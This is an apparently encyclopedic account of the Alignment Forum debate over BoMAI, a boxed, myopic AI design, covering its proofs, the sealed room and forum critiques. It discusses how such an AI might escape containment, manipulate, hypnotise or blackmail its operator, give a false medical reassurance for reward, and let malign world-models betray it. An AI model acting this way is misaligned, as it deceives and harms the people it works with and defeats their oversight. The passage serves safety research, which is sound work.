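# The Alignment Forum debate over BoMAI, a boxed and myopic AI design

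## The proposal posted in early 2019

Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, is a design for an artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that could solve any solvable problem people gave it. The computer scientists Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter proposed it as an example of a highly capable agent with no reason to seek power over the world. The computer sits in a sealed room with one person, and the program maximises only the reward it collects before the door opens. BoMAI is only theoretical, since running it as written would require simulating the entire world and many alternatives to it.

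Cohen presented the idea in a post now titled *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019) on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites for AI safety research. He published it before 1 April 2019, the date by which he promised to pay prizes for the best comments. A revised version followed on 30 May 2019, and by 17 February 2020 the work had appeared at AAAI, a large AI conference.

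### Reward hijacking

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, start from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that earn it a high numerical reward. To get general intelligence this way, people would have to construct a reward signal that expresses their satisfaction, write an algorithm that learns to maximise it, and make sure that the intended task earns more reward than anything else the agent could do. The last condition fails if the agent is capable enough to take over the world and neutralise everyone able to interfere. It could then set its own reward to the maximum for the rest of its lifetime, which would earn it more than doing the intended task. Cohen and colleagues call this reward hijacking and regard it as the correct way for a reward maximiser to behave.

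Their main example is AIXI, a mathematical agent that Hutter defined in his 2005 book. It considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, initially gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but theorists use it as a model of an ideal learner. Cohen and colleagues argue that it would eventually seek arbitrary power in order to intervene in its own reward. They made the same claim in a follow-up, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021). This behaviour is a special case of the Instrumental Convergence Thesis, Stephen Omohundro's idea that an agent with almost any goal will tend to pursue power because power helps it achieve that goal, and BoMAI is meant to be an exception.

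In the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Alex Turner objected that his own proposal, attainable utility preservation (AUP), was also a reward maximiser but did not have the hijacking problem. Cohen called AUP "really promising" and narrowed his claim. He had meant only algorithms with a proof of general intelligence, namely AIXI and a few other theoretical Bayesian agents with very large sets of hypotheses. The narrower claim leaves open whether some other reward maximiser might avoid hijacking by a different route.

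### The room and the episode

An agent would benefit from a takeover late, through all the rewards that follow it. BoMAI's set-up excludes those later rewards from the agent's calculation by dividing its run into episodes of a fixed number of timesteps.

At every timestep BoMAI's action is a string of text of limited length, which appears on a screen. A human operator, shut in the room with the computer, reads it and types a reply, which is BoMAI's observation, and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator is there to widen the range of tasks BoMAI can be given, not for safety. Cohen and colleagues say that an automatic scorer could do the job for simple tasks, but a person can also judge work that nobody knows how to score by program, such as an argument or a research agenda. In the thread Cohen gave the example of sending in an eminent cancer researcher to ask for a research proposal, which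 the researcher would then go out and test.

The room has one door and is supposed to let no information out while the door is shut. When the operator presses the button to open it, the computer finishes the episode before the door opens, giving every remaining timestep an empty observation and a reward of 0. The operator may then leave. The next episode starts only when an operator returns and begins it, and the door then locks again. A time limit prevents episodes from running forever. The first draft also called for an "amnesia antechamber", which the proof published in 2020 no longer needed.

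### How BoMAI chooses its actions

BoMAI starts with a countable set of world-models. Each is a program that predicts observations and rewards from the history so far and the actions taken, and each begins with a prior weight above zero. As evidence comes in, BoMAI shifts weight toward the world-models that predict better. It does this with Bayes' rule, multiplying each world-model's weight by the probability that model gave to what happened, then rescaling the weights so that they sum to one.

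At the start of episode $i$, BoMAI selects the single world-model with the most weight, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) model, written $\hat{\nu}^{(i)}$. It then finds the policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions in every situation that might arise) that maximises

$$V = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\hat{\nu}^{(i)}}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} r_{(i,j)}\right],$$

where $m$ is the number of timesteps in an episode and $r_{(i,j)}$ is the reward at step $j$ of episode $i$. The expectation is the one that the MAP model gives. The myopia of the design is in the upper limit of that sum. Rewards from episode $i+1$ onwards do not appear in the formula at all, so a plan that sacrificed reward now for a larger reward in a later episode would score worse than one that did not.

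An agent that only ever did what looked best could miss better options, so BoMAI sometimes hands over a whole episode to someone else. This person is the human mentor (the "human explorer" of the 2019 thread), who is separate from the operator and picks BoMAI's actions for the length of the episode. BoMAI also keeps a set of hypotheses about how the mentor chooses. Before each episode it computes the expected information gain, IG, which measures how far it expects its beliefs about the world and about the mentor to shift if the mentor takes over. Formally this is an expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance from one probability distribution to another. The chance of a mentor-led episode is

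$$p_{\text{exp}} = \min\{1,\ \eta \cdot \text{IG}\},$$

with $\eta$ a positive constant that the designers choose. With $\eta = 2$ and an expected gain of 0.1, the mentor would take the episode one time in five.

Wei Dai, a frequent writer on both sites, asked why a person should do the exploring when a program could. Cohen answered that the cleverer automatic methods he had considered were unsafe because they explore without limit. Such an agent, he wrote, "has to try killing everyone" in case that turned out to be a source of reward. A human mentor will not try that, but relying on one ties BoMAI's guaranteed performance to the mentor's.

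### What the intelligence theorems establish

BoMAI explores less over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that the squares of the exploration probabilities, added up over all episodes, have a finite expected sum, which means roughly that the probability falls faster than $1/\sqrt{i}$. This is because BoMAI starts with a finite amount to learn, and a mentor-led episode is likely only when a good deal of that remains. The theorem does not limit the total number of episodes the mentor must lead, since a probability that shrank like $1/i^{0.6}$ would satisfy it and still add up to infinity. Cohen and colleagues suggest that many copies of BoMAI could share one mentor, or that its owners could dismiss the mentor once they were satisfied, giving up any guarantee of further improvement.

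The second result is that BoMAI's expected reward per episode eventually matches or exceeds what the mentor would have earned. BoMAI learns to predict the results of its own policy accurately because it keeps following that policy and observing what happens. It also learns to predict the results of the mentor's policy, because the mentor keeps being called in while there is information left to gain. Once BoMAI can predict both, choosing the policy with the highest predicted reward can leave it far behind the mentor in only a finite number of episodes. Cohen and colleagues call this human-level intelligence because the result holds whatever task the reward represents. They also expect performance far above human level, because they doubt that anyone learns everything they could from their observations, but they label this as speculation.

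Both results assume that BoMAI's hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's true policy from the start. This assumption makes the design intractable and its guarantees slow to take effect. The proof's bound on exploration has the prior weight of the truth in its denominator. That weight would be minute for a complete description of the world, so the bound is finite but may be enormous.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned whether BoMAI was a good use of so much computation. Given a model of physics good enough to simulate a person, it seemed to him safer and more useful to simulate the person and give them a long time to think. He also pointed out that BoMAI's planning step searches an exponentially large space of action sequences, and bet that an equally large group of humans would do at least as well. Cohen replied that practical versions would replace the exhaustive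 search with something that needed less computation, and that BoMAI would get by on rough models, as people do, long before it had a perfect model of anything. Neither theorem covers those practical versions, and Cohen said that any approximation would need checking in case it broke the safety property.

### Why outside power should be useless

The argument for safety is short enough to give in full:

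1. BoMAI selects actions only to maximise the reward of the current episode.
2. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, which ends the episode.
3. By then the operator has already given all the rewards for that episode.
4. So no change in the outside world can help to raise the current episode's reward.

AIXI has no equivalent of the second and third steps, so a takeover would increase its reward but not BoMAI's. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that has no incentive to take over "unambitious". The term applies only to the outside world, and BoMAI may still seek whatever influence it can get inside the room, including over the operator.

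BoMAI acts on beliefs it has to learn from experience, so the conclusion holds only if outside influence is useless for reward and BoMAI's MAP world-model also represents it as useless. The room is there to secure the first condition, but the second needs something more, as Cohen and colleagues show with an example. The operator types a reward and the computer stores it in memory. One world-model predicts the number that the operator types, while another predicts the number that ends up in the memory cell. As long as nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two make identical predictions about everything BoMAI has seen. Yet under the second model, BoMAI could gain reward by tricking the operator into starting some process outside that would later alter the cell. Ordinary experience can't separate the two world-models, so the design has to favour the harmless one from the outset, through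 the prior.

One commenter praised this separation of fact from belief and wondered whether the box had to work at all if the agent could be made to believe it did. The convergence results give some reason to doubt that such a belief would last, because BoMAI's predictions about its own policy become accurate in the limit. A false belief about the room could persist only if BoMAI's behaviour never tested it.

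The commenter cousin_it objected to the first step instead, asking whether the BoMAI of episode 117 might recognise itself in the BoMAIs of episodes 116 and 118 and trade rewards with them, each acting for the others' benefit without communicating. That would bring back long-term goals. Cohen answered that BoMAI is a causal decision theorist, which counts only what its actions cause, so such trades are worth nothing to it. Another reply in the thread described BoMAI producing text that would cause people to run more copies of it, most of which would end episode 117 with high reward. Cohen granted that one could construct a world-model in which this would work. However, it would still require the operator to leave the room, which made it the same sort of case as the memory cell, and he relied on the prior to handle it too.

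### The prizes and the change of name

Cohen wrote that he believed the result was correct but did not want it to enter the academic record before the Alignment Forum had examined it. He had submitted the paper to IJCAI, another AI conference, where he could still edit or withdraw it. He opened separate comment threads to organise the criticism, with one for each of the proof's four assumptions and others for the box, general concerns and minor concerns. He promised at least $15 per comment, up to a total of $365, divided according to quality. If one person found an error and another repaired it, he expected to pay them about the same.

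The *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* page lists eight awards totaling $365. The largest, $120, went to Wei Dai for arguing that a world-model containing simulated aliens who predict accurately might have a short description. Christiano received $90 for working out the consequences of how the first draft's prior measured complexity, and another $35 for a point about simulated aliens. These three awards, about two thirds of the money, were for objections to the prior. Cohen rewrote that part of the design twice, the first time explicitly in response to Christiano.

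Wei Dai received a smaller award, $20, for objecting to the word "benign". The original post said that BoMAI was benign in the limit, by which Cohen meant that it had no goals in the outside world that would serve its reward. Dai pointed out that this matched neither ordinary usage nor any earlier technical definition. A "benign" BoMAI would still hack the operator's mind to obtain maximum reward, if that were possible. Cohen agreed that the design guaranteed nothing about the operator and said the intuition behind the term was "not existentially dangerous". Dai thought this also claimed too much, because whatever BoMAI did to the operator might have large effects on the outside world that BoMAI had not aimed at.

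Participants in the thread then looked for a word to replace "benign". Suggestions included "aligned", meaning that the agent's goals were too limited in scope to interfere with ours, and "domesticated", which Cohen was still considering when he wrote a follow-up post, *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*. He chose "unambitious", which one commenter had suggested, for the revision of 30 May 2019. He said there that he suspected the agent was benign for its entire lifetime, but that the title now read "asymptotically unambitious" because that was what he had formally shown. The published proof still uses "benign" as a technical term for a world-model in which an episode's rewards do not depend on outside events caused by that episode's actions.

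## Spring 2019: can the room be sealed and the operator trusted?

BoMAI has no use for outside power only if its actions cannot affect the outside world while it can still collect reward. One commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* doubted that a door with a kill switch could hold a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any person). Another, Joe Collman, asked Cohen to make clear that the seal was a requirement of the design, not an assumption. The builders would have to find and close every route out except the door, and suppose that BoMAI had already won over the operator. Cohen had left the room's construction out of his draft because he didn't consider it computer science. He described it in the comments instead, and a more careful version became Appendix C of the paper.

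### Cohen's room

The operator sits in a glass box. A near-vacuum surrounds the glass, followed by a concrete box, another near-vacuum and a second concrete box. A Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks electromagnetic signals, surrounds the outer concrete box. Every layer has an airtight door. The computer sits in the inner wall of the inner concrete box, so the operator can see the screen through the glass but cannot take the computer apart.

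The operator types observations and rewards by blocking laser beams that cross the glass box, instead of using a keyboard. Cohen imagined a few dozen beams in a row, with the operator blocking two at once to press a key. Blocking a separate beam, which serves as the door button, ends the episode, disarms the explosives, fills the vacuums with air and unlocks the doors.

The explosives are meant to stop anything that leaves by another route. Breaking the glass would let air into the first vacuum, and sensors measure the pressure in both vacuums. If the pressure rises in either, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the entire structure. Cohen and colleagues consider the danger to the operator much smaller than that of coal mining or space flight, and they think a nation or a large company could afford the system.

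### What could still get out

The operator takes only a body and some clothes into the glass box, which makes it possible to limit what they could do there. Appendix C rests on three physical assumptions:

1. Information can cross space only through vibrations in matter, packets of matter, light or gravitational waves.
2. The operator cannot start a nuclear reaction using only their body and clothes.
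3. The operator cannot control their emission of any particles with mass that pass through glass.

Given these conditions, Cohen and colleagues argue that builders could stop the operator from sending more than a chosen number of bits, X, to the outside during an episode. The ban on nuclear reactions caps the energy available for signalling. The Faraday cage stops light, and matter cannot leave without breaking the glass and setting off the explosives.

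Vibrations are the hardest to stop. Unless the apparatus is in orbit, at least one solid support has to run through the vacuums to hold up the glass box, and the operator could send pulses or a precise amount of heat through it. Very low frequencies change too slowly to carry much information within one episode, and very high ones need more energy than a person has, which leaves a finite band of frequencies to block. One section of the support would detect each vibration and produce an opposite one further along, as noise-cancelling headphones do. Because a real support has some thickness, the vibration can differ from one side to the other. Long, narrow stretches between rounds of cancelling would even out those differences. Another section would then add enough random noise to mask any remaining signal.

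Cohen and colleagues do not claim to have solved this engineering problem rigorously, and they give no value for X. They treat the other channels as distractions. A sensitive enough detector outside could in principle locate the operator by the neutrinos their body blocks, but neutrinos pass through almost everything, and a typical person blocks only one every few years. Lead on the outer wall would stop muons, another kind of penetrating particle. The gravitational waves from a person's movements are far too weak to detect with any known material.

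A small leak would not necessarily matter. To change BoMAI's reward, a signal would have to get out, something outside would have to respond, and the effect would have to come back before the episode ended. A few bits would be unlikely to achieve this unless an accomplice was already waiting for them. Myopia makes such an accomplice less likely, since BoMAI would have gained nothing in an earlier episode by recruiting one for a later episode.

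### Equipment and unknown physics

The commenter who distrusted the door called the room "pretty thorough from an engineering standpoint" but still would not rely on it. One reason was that the computer, its power supply, the cooling, the air supply and the input and output devices might all serve as tools or side channels. Cohen answered that the computer and its power supply were inside the inner concrete wall, with a second vacuum and the Faraday cage still around them, and that capping the power would limit the noise they could make. The operator could have some ice on the floor for cooling and an oxygen tank for air. These answers matter because the limit in Appendix C applies to signals from the operator, not from the computer.

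Some uses of BoMAI would also put more in the room. Cohen suggested replacing the operator with an automated system that would read BoMAI's text as a protein sequence, make the protein, measure some feature of its behaviour and assign a reward. He noted that this would require re-examining how well the box was sealed. The setup would lose the simplicity of having only a clothed person inside. Ordinary mistakes can also break isolation. The AI company Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that misconfigured tests had connected its models to real systems, though those tests involved nothing like Cohen's room.

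The commenter's larger worry was physics that nobody knows yet. Cohen had first suggested that an undiscovered channel would be harmless, since no one outside could be listening to it. The commenter replied that it might still push matter around or feed into some other channel, and Cohen agreed that his suggestion had been hasty. He maintained that he would be comfortable relying on an AI being unable to escape if he could prove that escape was physically impossible. The commenter pointed out that such a proof holds only within a model of physics, and that a superintelligent AI would probably understand physics better than its builders. For example, if faster-than-light travel by warping space turned out to be possible, the AI could use it to get out.

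Cohen replied that an isolated person or computer with a modest energy budget was extremely unlikely to be able to send information by any means not on his list. This seems reasonable for a person waving their arms in a glass box. It is weaker as a basis for a guarantee, because BoMAI might know more physics than the people making the estimate.

### The box dilemma

The same commenter also doubted that the room had any purpose. The commenter argued that either the AI does not want to get out, so the box need not be secure, or it cannot get out, so the AI need not be safe and probably won't be very useful. The commenter considered an AI that would be unsafe with unlimited power to be simply unsafe.

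BoMAI's goals depend on whether the room is sealed, contrary to the dilemma's premise. Cohen wrote elsewhere in the thread that BoMAI lacks goals in the outside world "if and only if the box is secure". Removing the seal would therefore give BoMAI a reason to leave that it did not have before.

Suppose there is a leak and BoMAI knows about it. If BoMAI can use the leak to affect the outside world, and the outside world can affect its reward before the episode ends, then power outside becomes useful again and the second step of the safety argument is false. The formal result also fails. It assumes that any accurate world-model in which outside events feed back into the reward needs more memory than the true world-model. With a usable leak, the true world-model also includes this feedback, so the assumption would require it to need more memory than itself, which is impossible.

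Cohen's "if and only if" is slightly too strong, though. A leak gives BoMAI no incentive to escape if BoMAI doesn't know about it or if it offers less reward than BoMAI can get inside the room. Conversely, BoMAI could try to escape from a perfectly sealed room if it mistakenly believed there was a leak.

So the dilemma does not show that the room is pointless, but the commenter still has grounds for distrust. Myopia and the box are not independent safeguards, because finding a way out would often give the agent a reason to use it.

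### Manipulating the operator

Even a perfect seal does not stop BoMAI from influencing the operator. Cohen asked Wei Dai how likely it was that hypnosis, or something like it, would be the best way to get the maximum reward. Dai put the chance above 0.9 for episodes with enough interactions and long enough answers. He added that limiting both might make the system safer.

Dai worried more about persuasion than hypnosis. BoMAI might talk the operator into a world view that implied being very generous to it, or give a series of answers that felt deeply insightful and invited more questions. The operator might then want to spread these ideas. Dai feared that bad but extremely persuasive ideas would permanently limit what humanity could achieve, for instance by preventing people from ever working out the right answers to important moral and philosophical questions. He did not expect the operator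 to seize power or cause human extinction. Cohen awarded Dai one of his prizes, $40, for "a plausible dangerous side-effect".

Cohen accepted that BoMAI might make its operator devoted to it. But he argued that most people with an unusual motive can't take over the world, and that BoMAI would have no reason to teach the operator how. He thought that, as a general rule, surprising things happen only when something optimises for them. Both men agreed that a superintelligence that set out to ruin humanity's values with a contagious idea would probably succeed. They disagreed about how likely an AI was to produce such an idea by accident while trying to win the love of one person in a closed room. Cohen thought history might offer some evidence, but he judged that even Christianity was neither contagious enough nor incompatible enough with a good future to count as an example.

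His rule is a sensible default, but it covers only part of Dai's scenario. BoMAI does optimise for convincing one listener, and an idea that strongly convinces one person is more likely than most to convince others. But nothing selects for large-scale harm. The danger therefore depends on how often very persuasive ideas happen to be disastrous, which neither of them could measure.

Cohen also argued that people could learn from failures. If the operator came out hypnotised, that would not be a catastrophe, and the designers could change the set-up and try again. Cohen and colleagues say the same about BoMAI deceiving its operator, but note that tinkering is no answer to failures that threaten humanity's existence. Dai thought that repeated attempts would make a disaster more likely. If BoMAI could manipulate the operator in 20 equally likely ways, one of them catastrophic, abandoning the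 design after the first incident would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe. Blocking each method after it appeared and trying again, up to five incidents, would raise the risk to 25%. Cohen was unconvinced because he thought accidental catastrophe was very unlikely to begin with. If only one method in a million were catastrophic, five incidents would carry a risk of one in 200,000. Dai is right that retrying adds risk, but whether the added risk is worth worrying about depends on what proportion of the methods are catastrophic, which nobody knows.

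### The medical example

BoMAI also has a reason to keep the operator in the room, because its rewards stop when the door opens. Dai gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment.

Suppose an episode has ten timesteps, each worth up to 1, and BoMAI earns the full 1 at the first. At step two the operator asks the question, and the true answer is yes. If BoMAI gives that answer, the operator may reward it with another 1 before leaving for the hospital. BoMAI then gets nothing for the remaining eight steps and ends with 2. If it says the symptoms are harmless and the operator believes it, the total could reach 10. Even if the operator were unimpressed and gave only 0.3 at each of the last nine steps, the total would be 3.7. BoMAI therefore loses reward by telling the truth unless the question comes at the last step.

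Dai offered this as a counterexample to Cohen's claim that BoMAI would carry out whatever task people wanted. Cohen conceded that he had been "a bit sloppy". The task has to be one that the operator can turn into a reward without leaving the room. It can be to give an answer that the operator finds plausible, but not to give the true answer to a difficult question.

As a fix, Dai suggested letting the operator enter one total reward for the episode at any time, or several rewards with only the last one counting. BoMAI does not need a reward at every step, because it chooses its policy for the whole episode at the start. Cohen agreed that a single reward could end the episode. In the example, the operator could then hear "go to hospital" at step two, award the full amount and leave, and BoMAI would lose no reward by telling the truth.

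It would not gain anything either, because a false reassurance would earn the same reward if the operator believed it. The operator has to enter the reward before any doctor can check the answer. Dai claimed only that his change would partly solve the problem, and that seems right. It stops rewarding BoMAI for detaining the operator, but still rewards answers that merely look good. The published version of BoMAI keeps a reward at every timestep.

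### Manipulation as a safety valve

Another criticism was that manipulation was what made BoMAI safe. A commenter argued that once BoMAI was powerful enough, it would manipulate the operator whenever it expected a reward below 1, so it would never solve a problem harder than manipulating the operator. The commenter called this a "safety valve" because BoMAI would not attempt anything more difficult, including escape, as long as it had an easy way to get its reward without doing the task.

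This creates a conflict between safety and usefulness. To get useful work out of BoMAI, its owners would want an operator who resists manipulation and gives high rewards sparingly, but such an operator would make other routes to reward more attractive. Suppose honest work would earn BoMAI 6 points out of 10, manipulating a gullible operator 9.5, and getting outside help through a leak 7. BoMAI would manipulate the operator and ignore the leak. If a more resistant operator reduced the reward from manipulation to 5, the leak would become the best option.

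Cohen disagreed about where the safety came from. He argued that the option worth 7 does not exist in a sealed room, so if the operator resists manipulation, BoMAI's best choice is honest work. He also expected manipulation to be hard compared with other tasks, and thought the designers could make it harder if necessary. He accepted the commenter's conclusion for a room that was not secure, but doubted that promising the agent a high reward for meeting a few requirements would save anyone.

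The commenter had already noted that the valve fails for an agent that prefers a 99.99% chance of its reward to a 99.98% chance. BoMAI has this preference because it maximises expected reward, so an easy route to reward would not keep it from escaping if escape were even slightly better. A gullible operator therefore offers some protection but no guarantee if the room leaks, and the valve is unnecessary if the room is sealed.

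*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* recommends something similar as a deliberate policy. It argues that developers should consider satisfying an AI's unintended preferences when this takes few resources, as long as they have not caught the AI behaving dangerously. One of its other conditions is that this must not make the AI less useful. BoMAI's safety valve would fail that condition, because an agent that can get full reward by manipulating its operator has no reason to do the work.

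### A second observer

Cohen proposed dividing the room in half to make manipulation harder. The first operator would talk to BoMAI as before, while a second watched for signs of hypnosis or attempts by the first to communicate with the second. If the second operator saw either, they could end the episode immediately but do nothing else. Elsewhere in the thread, Cohen described a stricter monitor who could set all the episode's rewards to 0.

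An observer who can cancel all the rewards deters manipulation considerably more than one who can only end the episode. Suppose successful manipulation would earn BoMAI 10 points and honest work would earn 6, and an observer who noticed the manipulation would do so halfway through, when it had already earned 5. If the observer can only end the episode, BoMAI does better by working honestly only when the chance of being caught is above 80%. If the observer can cancel all the rewards, that threshold falls to 40%.

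Either figure may be hard to reach for the kind of manipulation Dai feared most. A trance might be easy to notice, but an operator whom BoMAI was slowly converting to a new world view could look like someone having a good conversation. Cohen did not rely on the first version working. He cared more that the designers could keep improving it, which again raises his disagreement with Dai about the risk of repeated attempts.

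One participant also questioned whether the owners could be trusted, since they would be tempted to remove the safety measures and run the system continuously in the real world. Cohen replied that they would not do so if they believed it would wipe out humanity, and that his algorithm did not create the temptation. The participant answered that competition between groups, such as Chinese and American developers, would still push people towards riskier choices. Cohen considered this a separate problem for treaties to address. However, owners who already had a working BoMAI would only need to open the room, which is much easier than building a dangerous AI from scratch.

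### Blackmail

Cohen and colleagues regard blackmail as more serious than deception. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gave it a high reward. Since it does not care about the outside world, it would have no incentive to call off the damage afterwards.

They give two reasons for not considering this extremely dangerous. First, BoMAI can affect the outside world only through an operator who has left the room and acts, knowingly or not, as its agent. A threatened operator could therefore defeat the threat by doing nothing in the outside world, so it is hard for BoMAI to make a credible threat. Second, they think a threat to destroy humanity would probably not be the most credible one available.

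Doing nothing is a demanding defence because an operator who might be carrying out BoMAI's plan without knowing it could not safely act on anything from that episode, or perhaps even repeat it to anyone. The episode's useful results would therefore be lost as well. The defence also depends on the operator believing that the room is sealed. If BoMAI convinced a frightened operator that it had found a leak, its threat could earn it the reward even if there was no leak.

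## 2019 to 2021: the speed prior, its critics and its replacement

The sealed room does not by itself stop BoMAI from adopting a dangerous world-model. Between 2019 and 2021, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter changed their method for steering it away from such models, mostly because of objections on the forum.

### A world-model that experience cannot refute

Cohen and colleagues make the memory-cell example precise with two world-models, $\nu^{\star}$ and $\nu^{\dagger}$. The first simulates the world until the operator enters an observation and a reward, then outputs them. The second simulates another year and outputs whatever the computer's memory holds by then for that timestep. As long as nobody tampers with the memory, the ratio of their weights stays constant.

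Under $\nu^{\dagger}$, BoMAI's best policy is to have the operator create an agent outside the box that gains power and edits the memory to show maximum rewards, if the agent can do so within the year. Cohen and colleagues therefore call $\nu^{\dagger}$ malign. Evidence against $\nu^{\dagger}$ would arrive only after BoMAI had acted on that world-model. In the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen said it had taken him months to notice $\nu^{\dagger}$.

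### The amnesia chamber

The first design tried to penalise $\nu^{\dagger}$ for being slow by using a speed prior, a starting distribution that gives more weight to world-models needing less computation. Each world-model was limited to $\ell$ computation steps per episode, and BoMAI multiplied its starting weight by $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. A smaller $\beta$ penalises slow models more.

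Simulating a year ahead does not necessarily take more computation in the long run, because $\nu^{\dagger}$ would have to simulate that year eventually. It wastes computation only if it simulates the wrong future and has to start again. To make the future less predictable, Cohen had the operator enter an antechamber after each episode and, with a fixed probability, take a drug that caused retrograde amnesia. To simulate the following year, $\nu^{\dagger}$ had to predict whether the operator would take the drug, while $\nu^{\star}$ could wait until the outcome was known.

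An ordinary coin toss might not have worked, because a more sophisticated version of $\nu^{\dagger}$ could model it as irrelevant to everything else. The operator's amnesia is harder to model that way. If a world-model predicts the same future whether or not the operator remembers the episode, it presumably does not represent the operator carrying information out of the room, so it is benign.

In their May 2019 revision, Cohen and colleagues assumed that each wrong guess would make a malign model of this kind waste at least some fixed number of steps. Suppose the chance of amnesia is one half and each error wastes 1,000 steps. Then $\nu^{\dagger}$ falls behind by an average of 500 steps per episode, whatever it guesses. With $\beta = 0.9$, this reduces its weight by a factor of about $10^{23}$.

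David Krueger won one of Cohen's prizes for questioning whether the extra computation would be wasted. He argued that operators think about the future when they decide what to type, so an accurate world-model has to simulate those thoughts, and $\nu^{\dagger}$ could reuse them when it simulates the future itself. Cohen accepted that some of the computation might be reusable, but he needed only some of it to be wasted, and he did not expect an operator to imagine every outside event that mattered.

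### Simulated aliens

Wei Dai described a malign world-model that needed no memory tampering. Simulating quantum physics exactly on an ordinary computer takes exponentially many steps, so the speed prior gives very little weight to the true world-model. For a long time, a faster world-model will have the highest weight, and Dai suggested that it might be a program containing an alien superintelligence.

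In the version Cohen went on to discuss, the program simulates a simple universe in which life evolves. The inhabitants discover that part of their universe serves as an output channel and that they might use it to influence a richer world. They predict the operator accurately until BoMAI relies on them. Then they change their predictions so that BoMAI outputs something that hacks the operator's mind and lets the inhabitants take over.

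Cohen first replied that the aliens must use some prediction method, which he called Algorithm A. A program that simulates aliens, runs A and later betrays BoMAI has to be slower than A alone, so it should get less weight. Dai answered that this program might still be shorter than A. He compared the problem to finding the shortest program that would get a robot from a planet without technology to another star. That program is probably a general intelligence that wants to reach a star, since writing out the solutions it would invent could take far more space. If $\beta$ were very close to 1, the speed penalty would be too small to decide which program got more weight. With $\beta = 1 - 10^{-15}$, a million extra steps would reduce a model's weight by only one part in a billion.

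Paul Christiano put the argument in terms of bits. If the laws of physics take $n$ bits to write down and a fast approximation takes $N$ bits, with $N \gg n$, a program that contains the approximation directly needs all $N$ bits. A program that relies on aliens needs only about $n$, because the aliens can find the physics and work out the approximation by reasoning.

Christiano noted that the speed prior also contains a program that simply does science, which needs only slightly more than $n$ bits. He considered this program part of the problem, because a program that reasons its way to good predictions may be a malign agent. Cohen thought the program helped his case, because adding a later betrayal would make it longer. Christiano asked for a concrete search method that no goal-directed reasoner would beat on length and speed together. Cohen had none in mind, though he expected powerful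 methods to have short descriptions of their own.

In his reply, Cohen treats betrayal as something that requires an extra instruction. But an agent with its own goals may not need one, since predicting well and then betraying BoMAI could be its best way to achieve those goals. His argument therefore depends on there being a short program that reasons well but has no such goals, and neither man could show that one exists.

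### Overhead and the choice of β

Cohen's other defence was that simulating aliens wastes computation. He was 75% confident that simulating a universe with life in it would cause an "egregious slowdown", and 97% confident that running an algorithm inside such a simulation would take at least twice as long as running it directly.

One commenter replied that the simulated physics could contain a bug that let the aliens run code at full speed. Cohen answered that each world-model was a fixed machine, with no underlying programming language for the aliens to break into. They then discussed aliens whose machine already included the most heavily used part of their prediction method. This would recover most of the lost speed, but Cohen pointed out that every built-in part made the program longer. If everything were built in, the program would be an ordinary predictor with a betrayal added, which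 would be longer than the predictor alone. Cohen had argued against the designs with nothing built in and with everything built in, but he had no proof about those in between.

If malign models are slower, a small enough $\beta$ should exclude them, but it also makes BoMAI less capable. With a tiny $\beta$, the winning world-model outputs random bits, which is harmless but useless. Cohen recommended starting at a safe low value and raising it, which he called approaching "from below". Dai asked how anyone would know when to stop. There might be no value at which BoMAI was both safe and capable enough to be useful, and finding the upper limit by trial and error would be dangerous.

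Another comment noted that even a small $\beta$ would not keep BoMAI simple forever. The penalty applies once, while the advantage of predicting better grows with every episode, so BoMAI eventually favors the most accurate world-model. Cohen explained that $\beta$ only had to stop a malign model from beating an equally accurate benign one by being simpler, and did not have to outweigh accuracy.

He also proposed leaving $\beta$ at a safe value and gradually excluding the fastest world-models until BoMAI reached human-level performance. This answers Dai's request for a procedure, but it relies on the same claim about overhead, that malign models take at least a constant factor longer than the corresponding benign ones. Cohen said he needed to think about the idea more carefully.

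### The lookup table

Christiano also found a flaw in how the first draft measured simplicity. BoMAI weighted each world-model by the length of the shortest program that could write out its description. The speed penalty applied to the world-model while it ran, but not to the program that wrote it, so any amount of computation done beforehand went unpenalized.

Suppose that simulating the room for an episode takes at least $10^{15}$ steps and that $\beta$ is below 0.999. The weight of the intended world-model then shrinks by at least

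$$0.999^{10^{15}} \approx e^{-10^{12}}.$$

A rival program could start from the same physics, calculate the predictions for the first $N$ episodes under every possible sequence of actions and observations, and store them in a lookup table. The resulting world-model would only need to look up its answers. Its description would be longer by a few bits plus the bits needed to specify $N$, and even a number as large as $10^{10^{100}}$ takes few symbols to write.

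The intended model would win only if specifying $N$ took about $10^{12}$ extra bits. Christiano calculated that this would happen only once $N$ exceeded the busy beaver number for $10^{12}$, which is roughly the longest a program of that length can run before stopping. The speed penalty would have no effect until then, and BoMAI would have become extremely intelligent long before.

Cohen had thought about precomputed predictions but did not remember noticing how bad the problem is before the limit is reached. Christiano also wanted to know whether goal-directed reasoners like Dai's aliens would at some point dominate the prior. Cohen put the chance at about 1 in 5, said this was very high for practical purposes, and conceded the point.

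He still thought that planning with a single world-model offered some protection. If BoMAI averaged over many models, he expected that a group of malign ones with a tenth or even a fiftieth of the total weight could take over the world. With MAP planning, malign models cannot combine their weight, so one of them would need more weight than any other model. Christiano's example suggested that this could happen, since for most possible laws of physics the simplest accurate model might contain a malign reasoner.

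### Finitely many bad episodes

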